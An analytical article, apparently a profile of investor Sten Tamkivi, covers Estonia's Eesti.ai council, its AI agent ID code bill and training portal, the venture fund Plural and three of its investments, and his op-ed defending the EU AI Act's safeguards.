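Funding is a weak point. At the launch the government planned to start with existing support schemes and EU funds and to settle the budget in spring or summer. By late May it hadn't announced a total. Gołębiowska doubted there was much room for new spending, with the central bank forecasting a deficit of 4.4% of GDP and defence taking more than 5%.

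### An identity code for AI agents

In June, the council made its most ambitious proposal, recommending official digital identities for AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks on its own. Michal backed the idea. The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) explains that without these identities, someone who wants an agent to deal with paperwork may have to give it access to all their rights, services and data, even if the task needs very little of that access.

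Under the June plan, the owner would give the agent limited powers. An agent might be able to view data but change nothing, or prepare a document, or make payments up to a set amount. A shopkeeper, for example, could let an agent draft her tax return but not submit it. The tax office's system would check the agent's code, identify its owner and permissions, and accept the draft. If the agent tried to submit the return, the system would reject it. A record of each step would let an auditor find out who had authorised what if something went wrong.

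The plan drew attention abroad, including Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026), but the government's draft that autumn was much narrower. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) describes an "agent code", linked to a person and kept in a shared register where authorities can check whom an agent is acting for. The first draft would have let companies register agents too, and let each person have several. The revised plan starts with individuals only and limits each to one agent.

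Cybernetica, an IT company that helped build Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of objections. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory, and potentially dangerous if adopted as written. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. The agent would also need a way to prove its identity and sign documents that was as strong as an Estonian ID card. Otherwise people would be giving broad powers to something easier to break into than their own accounts, and security would get worse overall. By the deadline, only the State Chancellery had approved the draft, without the support of any ministry.

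The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, replied that the codes wouldn't give agents identities and would only help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. That makes the plan less risky, but also very different from the "digital identities" Michal had announced in June. Because registration is voluntary, an unregistered agent could still access a service with its owner's login.

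The cabinet approved the bill anyway on 12 November. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that it would amend the Public Information Act. It needs parliament's consent to become law. Supporters called it a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt, according to Деловые ведомости. Starting with one agent per person is a sensible way to test a register, but the useful part of the June plan was the limits on what an agent may do. The state's information system authority (RIA) is working on those limits separately. Its *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a project to verify agents' authority, settle who is responsible and make their actions traceable. Until something like it works, the code will mostly just identify agents.

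### The €10 million portal

The skills programme started fastest. Between April and June, about 1,200 people attended 35 workshops in six cities, and the organisers aimed for 10,000 participants by the end of the year. The overall target is 100,000, which would take about 2,900 workshops at the pilot's average of 34 people each. In April the target covered only workshops, but by October, perhaps unsurprisingly, it also counted "other learning activities".

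To reach them, the State Chancellery wants a website, minu.eesti.ai, and in October it was looking for a company to build and run it for €10 million. Daily Baltic's *State Chancellery seeks partner for 10 million euro AI training platform* (2026) lists what the money should buy: 1,000 short lessons, a network of at least 50 trainers, workshops and their promotion, and a system for booking and tracking courses. That is about €100 for each person in the target, which is defensible if most of them learn something. Some of the technical demands look excessive. The home page, for example, must handle 400,000 visitors at once, four times the number of people the programme hopes to train.

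The education ministry objected on 22 October. In a letter to the State Chancellery, its secretary general, Triin Laasi-Õige, asked why the state couldn't expand its existing websites, which include an information system for adult education and an online academy for public employees. Daily Baltic's *Education ministry challenges plan for new AI training portal* (2026) reports that the ministry wanted to see any cost comparison. The ministry has an interest in protecting its own systems, but this is fair to ask before spending €10 million, and the State Chancellery should have been able to answer it before advertising the contract.

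The ministry also wanted to know who would own the portal and pay for it once the three-year partnership ended. The 15 projects were expected to end about two years before that.

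## Plural, and the case for cutting red tape but keeping AI safeguards

While Tamkivi was advising the state, his day job was investing. According to his Creative Destruction Lab biography, he has invested full time since 2020, but NFX lists him at Topia until 2021. ArcticStartup described him as returning from paternity leave when he launched his first investment firm. Most likely he stopped working at Topia some months before he formally left.

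### From Taavet+Sten to Plural

The firm began in February 2021 as Taavet+Sten, a partnership between Tamkivi and Taavet Hinrikus, the former Skype employee who had co-founded Wise. Both were already angel investors. Hinrikus had made around 150 investments and Tamkivi 40 or 50, according to *Inside Taavet+Sten* (Lewin, 2022). Tamkivi told Lewin that investing alone was lonely and that he likes "banter".

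The partners still took no outside money. Hinrikus told Fortune (2021) that this let them wait the 10 to 15 years it can take to build a great company. They planned several dozen deals a year, with first cheques of €500,000 to €2 million, and tried to avoid board seats.

They had invested in Bolt, Skeleton Technologies and Pactum, whose founders later joined Tamkivi on the Eesti.ai council. Unless he had sold his shares by then, he had a stake in the companies of three of the four people named to the council with him at its launch. That makes the council an even narrower circle than Burns described.

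Taavet+Sten is now called Skaala and is building a Tallinn business hub for 100 companies and 1,000 workers, according to Estonia.ee. Tamkivi is also a founding partner of Creative Destruction Lab Estonia, a branch of an international programme in which experienced entrepreneurs mentor young science and technology companies.

Plural, by contrast, mostly invests other people's money. Tamkivi and Hinrikus launched it on 28 June 2022 with Ian Hogarth, who had co-founded the concert-listings service Songkick, and Khaled Helioui, who had run the games company Bigpoint. *Entrepreneurs launch new €250 million start-up fund Plural* (Huet, 2022) gives the first fund's size as €250 million, while *Plural confirms the rumours of a new €1bn fund* (Butcher, 2026) gives it as €260 million, perhaps because a little more money arrived after the launch. A second fund of €400 million followed in January 2024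 (Tech.eu, *Plural launches a new €400M fund to back world-changing startups*, 2024).

In November 2026 Plural announced that it had raised another €1 billion. About two thirds is for new early-stage investments, and the rest is mainly for further investment in the most successful companies it already backs. Stanislavova (2026), in *Estonia's Plural Raises €1B to Back European Deep Tech*, notes that this is more than all Baltic venture capital and private equity firms raised in 2025. The comparison is a bit lopsided, because Plural also has offices in London and Paris and raises money on both sides of the Atlantic.

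Two months before Plural's launch, Tamkivi complained to Lewin that there was "not enough very long capital". He doubted that a fund with a ten-year life could pay for a breakthrough in fusion energy. Plural has since backed Proxima Fusion from its earliest stage. Outside investors normally want their money back within about ten years, so Plural may face the problem he described. But university endowments and foundations, which supply the largest share of the new money, can wait longer than most.

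### Do founders make better investors?

Plural's founders thought European founders were missing out on advice from people who had started companies themselves. They told EU-Startups (2022) that over half of the general partners at American venture firms have founded a company, against 8% in Europe. Tamkivi had similarly told Lewin that when a venture firm and ten angels invest together, the firm gets the board seat, but founders often say the angels helped most, because the angels have "scar tissue".

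The comparison is weak evidence, since American startups also have a larger single market and much more capital. A better test would compare Plural's returns with those of other funds that started in 2022 and invested at the same stage in the same industries. Even then, Plural might do well because famous founders see the best companies first, rather than because their advice is good. The first fund probably won't have paid out in full until the early 2030s.

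Plural partner Pierre-Dimitri Gore-Coty told Butcher that the firm's companies had raised €3 billion from investors in the year to November 2026. So other investors think highly of them, but those investors could be wrong. Gore-Coty also said that energy costs and weak defences had turned the niche bets of 2022 into national priorities. Plural deserves credit for making those bets early, but an investor who had never founded anything would also have done well by backing defence companies in 2022.

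Plural also advertises that its partners have worked with over 10% of European startups valued at more than $1 billion. That figure could include companies they founded or backed as angel investors before Plural existed.

Plural's larger ambition is a "GDP-level impact", as Hinrikus told UKTN (2024). Tech Talks Daily (2023) attributes the same hope to Tamkivi. A company's contribution to GDP is roughly the wages it pays plus its profits, so a high valuation doesn't add to GDP. The EU's economy produces about €18 trillion a year, and 0.1% of that is €18 billion. To show an impact on that scale, Plural would need many large companies that produce things in Europe, and some reason to think they wouldn't have succeeded without its money.

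Tamkivi's optimism may come from Estonia, where one company can make a visible difference. He told Lewin that startups made up 2–3% of Estonian GDP. The tech industry was growing by 25% a year, ten times as fast as the whole economy, and he thought it could reach a third of GDP by 2030. At those rates, startups alone would reach only 10–15%. The wider tech industry could reach a third if it started at about 7%, which is possible.

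"Incentives predict what people do," Tamkivi writes in his Plural profile. Plural charges investors half the usual management fee, the yearly payment that covers a fund's running costs, so its partners depend more on making a profit. But if the usual fee is 2%, Plural's 1% fee on €1 billion brings in €10 million a year, twice what the full 2% would have brought in on its first fund.

Each partner also promises to take on only two or three companies a year. At that rate, six partners would back 36 to 54 companies over three years, leaving €12–19 million of the new early-stage money per company. Plural's investments in 2024 ranged from about €1 million to €15 million, so it will probably have to invest more in each company than before if the partners keep that promise.

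### Three companies he backed

Tamkivi's speaker biography for SXSW London lists Monumental, IXI and Labrys among the investments he has led.

Monumental, based in Amsterdam, builds small self-driving robots that lay bricks. It works as a subcontractor and charges by the brick or square metre. Plural co-led a $25 million round in February 2024. Tamkivi told Fortune (2024) that the way to profit from the AI boom is to go after narrow markets where the technology meets a specific need. *He sold his last company to Palantir* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Monumental had more than 150 robots on European building sites and had raised another $32 million to expand, including into the United States.

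Plural's *Why we invested in Monumental* defends the company's robots by arguing that they do work nobody is available to do. If the Netherlands needs 100,000 new homes a year and has bricklayers for 70,000, robots can build the other 30,000. But if the robots become cheaper than people, builders will want them for the first 70,000 too. The state would then lose the tax on those bricklayers' wages, which is the problem in Tamkivi's own "super-efficiency paradox".

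IXI, a Finnish company, is developing glasses that focus themselves. Sensors in the frame track the eyes, software works out how far away the wearer is looking, and the lenses change focus to match. One pair could replace bifocals. Plural led a $36.5 million round in April 2025, according to Tech.eu's *IXI raises $36.5M for autofocus glasses that promise sharper, smarter vision* (2025). In *Why we invested in IXI*, Tamkivi emphasizes the founders' experience. One worked on the Nokia 3310 phone and the other sold a graphics company to NVIDIA. He adds that, in his mid-forties, he is now in the target audience. IXI was still preparing its launch in January 2026, according to ARY News' *Finnish startup IXI reveals 'autofocus' smart glasses to replace varifocals* (2026).

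Labrys, a London company, makes software for coordinating soldiers, aid workers and civilians in dangerous places. A coordinator posts a task and someone on the ground accepts it. The software checks that person's identity, confirms where and when they took any photos, and pays them in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. Tamkivi writes in *Why we invested in Labrys* that Ukraine's emergency services used it after the breach of the Kakhovka dam. Another investor, Project A, republished his post as *Labrys* and said that Plural and Tamkivi led the $20 million funding round.

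The founders of Labrys served in the British armed forces and had never built a technology company. That makes Labrys a better test of Plural's thesis than IXI, whose founders already knew how to run one. According to Gore-Coty, nearly half of Plural's companies have repeat founders, who presumably need a former founder's advice least.

### The article with Risto Uuk

On 20 May 2025, Tamkivi took a public position on AI regulation that was unusual for a startup investor. Large technology companies were pressing the EU to loosen its AI Act, which came into force in 2024 and applies in stages. In *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*, Uuk and Tamkivi (2025) argued that loosening the Act would not help European startups. Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, joined the Eesti.ai council a year later.

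General-purpose AI models can perform many tasks, and the Act puts extra safety duties on the most capable ones. About ten companies in the world build models that capable. Uuk and Tamkivi argue that companies like Google and Meta can easily afford these duties, and that lifting them wouldn't reduce European startups' obligations.

This is mostly convincing. Gore-Coty himself told Butcher that Europe "may not be home to the leading model labs". But the duties could still hurt startups indirectly, which Uuk and Tamkivi don't discuss. A developer might respond to the duties by raising its prices or releasing a model later in Europe, which would hurt startups that build on that model.

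Uuk and Tamkivi next defend third-party evaluation, in which a body independent of the developer tests a model for risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of human control. They call it "ludicrous" to claim that such rich companies would find this unworkable, and say the claim contradicts commitments the companies made at summits in Britain and Seoul and to the White House. A company that made such promises voluntarily can reasonably oppose a legal duty to test, but it can't easily argue that testing is impossible. The article also compares AI with medicines, which must pass independent review before sale.

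They cite a survey of experts by researchers at Stanford, KU Leuven, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Uuk's own employer, the Future of Life Institute. Between 62% and 87% of the experts agreed that third-party assessment helps reduce systemic risks, and nearly all thought it technically feasible. They don't say how many experts took part, how the researchers chose them or why the figure varies so much.

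Those details matter because people who study AI risks may favor testing more than the engineers who would have to arrange it do. At the low end, more than a third of the experts didn't agree, so "strong expert consensus" overstates the result. A technically feasible test can still be slow or expensive.

Uuk and Tamkivi blame national bureaucracy for holding startups back. In Estonia, founders can register a company online in ten minutes for about €200. In Belgium, they pay over €1,000 in notary fees and have to meet a bank in person, and the process can take weeks. In Greece or Italy, it can take months. EU rules can't be the cause of the difference, because they are the same in all these countries.

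That is true, but EU rules could still be slowing founders down everywhere. The registration example is also minor, since the extra €800 or so is less than 0.1% of a €1 million investment and a founder pays it once.

Their point about expansion is stronger. A startup that crosses a border inside the EU finds it harder to hire, raise money and serve customers, because each country has its own requirements. They also cite the law professor Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy laws and aversion to risk. Tamkivi could have cited Monumental, one of his own investments. Its robots work with whatever bricks and mortar a contractor already uses, and its founder told Lazarus that he planned it this way to get around differing building codes.

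As a remedy, Uuk and Tamkivi want more common EU standards, so that each country recognises documents from the others. If an Estonian company's documents were accepted across the EU, a founder could choose the best place to register without giving up customers elsewhere, and slow countries would have more reason to improve. Common standards could therefore support Teleport's hope that governments would compete, even though they leave less to compete over.

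They compare dropping AI tests to dropping safety checks on Chinese toys, which wouldn't help Europe make more toys of its own. The comparison works for duties that fall almost entirely on large foreign companies, but other parts of the AI Act apply to European companies too.

### The founders who wanted a pause

Six weeks later, close to 30 European founders and investors signed a letter calling on the EU to pause the Act's rollout. Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, drafted it after Sweden's prime minister demanded a freeze. According to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025), the signatories included the heads or co-founders of Lovable, whose AI tool writes software, and Legora, which makes AI tools for lawyers.

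Their best argument was that the rules for general-purpose models were due within weeks, but the EU still hadn't finished the code of practice explaining how to follow them. It is hard to design a product around a rule while officials are still negotiating what it means. The signatories wanted a "well-calibrated pause" and a workable plan, not repeal.

They also worried about cost. Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's new company, said big companies could afford lawyers and compliance staff, while startups might not have the resources. If compliance cost €200,000 a year, for example, it would take 10% of a startup's €2 million budget but only 0.001% of a large company's €20 billion budget. A law meant to restrain large companies could therefore protect them from competition. Elf added that investors might start avoiding European companies because of the extra risk. Plural's latest €1 billion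 suggests that many haven't, although much of that money is for defence and energy.

Much of this is compatible with what Uuk and Tamkivi wrote, because they were defending a different part of the Act. Companies like Lovable and Legora mostly build products on other companies' models, so they have more to fear from the rules on "high-risk" systems. Those rules cover AI in sensitive areas such as schools, medicine and biometric identification, and can apply to a startup with ten employees. Uuk and Tamkivi barely discuss them.

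But the founders asked for a pause in the whole rollout, including the duties on the ten or so richest developers. Nothing Elf said about the cost to startups justifies a pause for Google. Delaying only the high-risk rules, and only for small companies, would have addressed most of the founders' complaints and kept the safeguards that Uuk and Tamkivi cared about.

Both sides also worried that AI rules or their enforcement would vary between countries, but they drew opposite conclusions. Uuk and Tamkivi cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argued that the code of practice would prevent a patchwork of national rules. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company whose chief operating officer signed the letter, warned that without a common baseline each country would enforce the Act differently. The EU's best course was to finish the code if it was nearly ready, but the founders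 had the better case for waiting if it was going to be late or vague.

### What happened to the rules

The founders didn't get their pause that summer. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, although under the original timetable the European Commission couldn't fine developers for breaking them until a year later.

The Commission then proposed changes to the Act in a package called the AI Omnibus. By spring 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had their own versions and were about to negotiate a final text. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, 40 organisations asked all three institutions to reject the package, which they said would leave people without "adequate and timely protection" from high-risk AI.

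One dispute was over a public database of high-risk systems. Under the original Act, a company that decides its system isn't high-risk still has to register it. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement. Parliament and the Council kept it but cut some of the information companies must provide, including their reason for exempting themselves. The organisations also objected that bodies protecting fundamental rights would find it harder to get documents from companies, and that Parliament's version would weaken protection for patients when doctors use AI.

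The letter predates the final negotiations, so the amendments may have changed. It is mostly about high-risk systems and doesn't show whether the duties on general-purpose models would change. The EU was moving towards what the founders wanted, at least on high-risk systems. Tamkivi could support some of that without contradicting himself, because he and Uuk had called for "robust regulations for powerful digital tools developed by well-funded companies", and most startups are not well funded.
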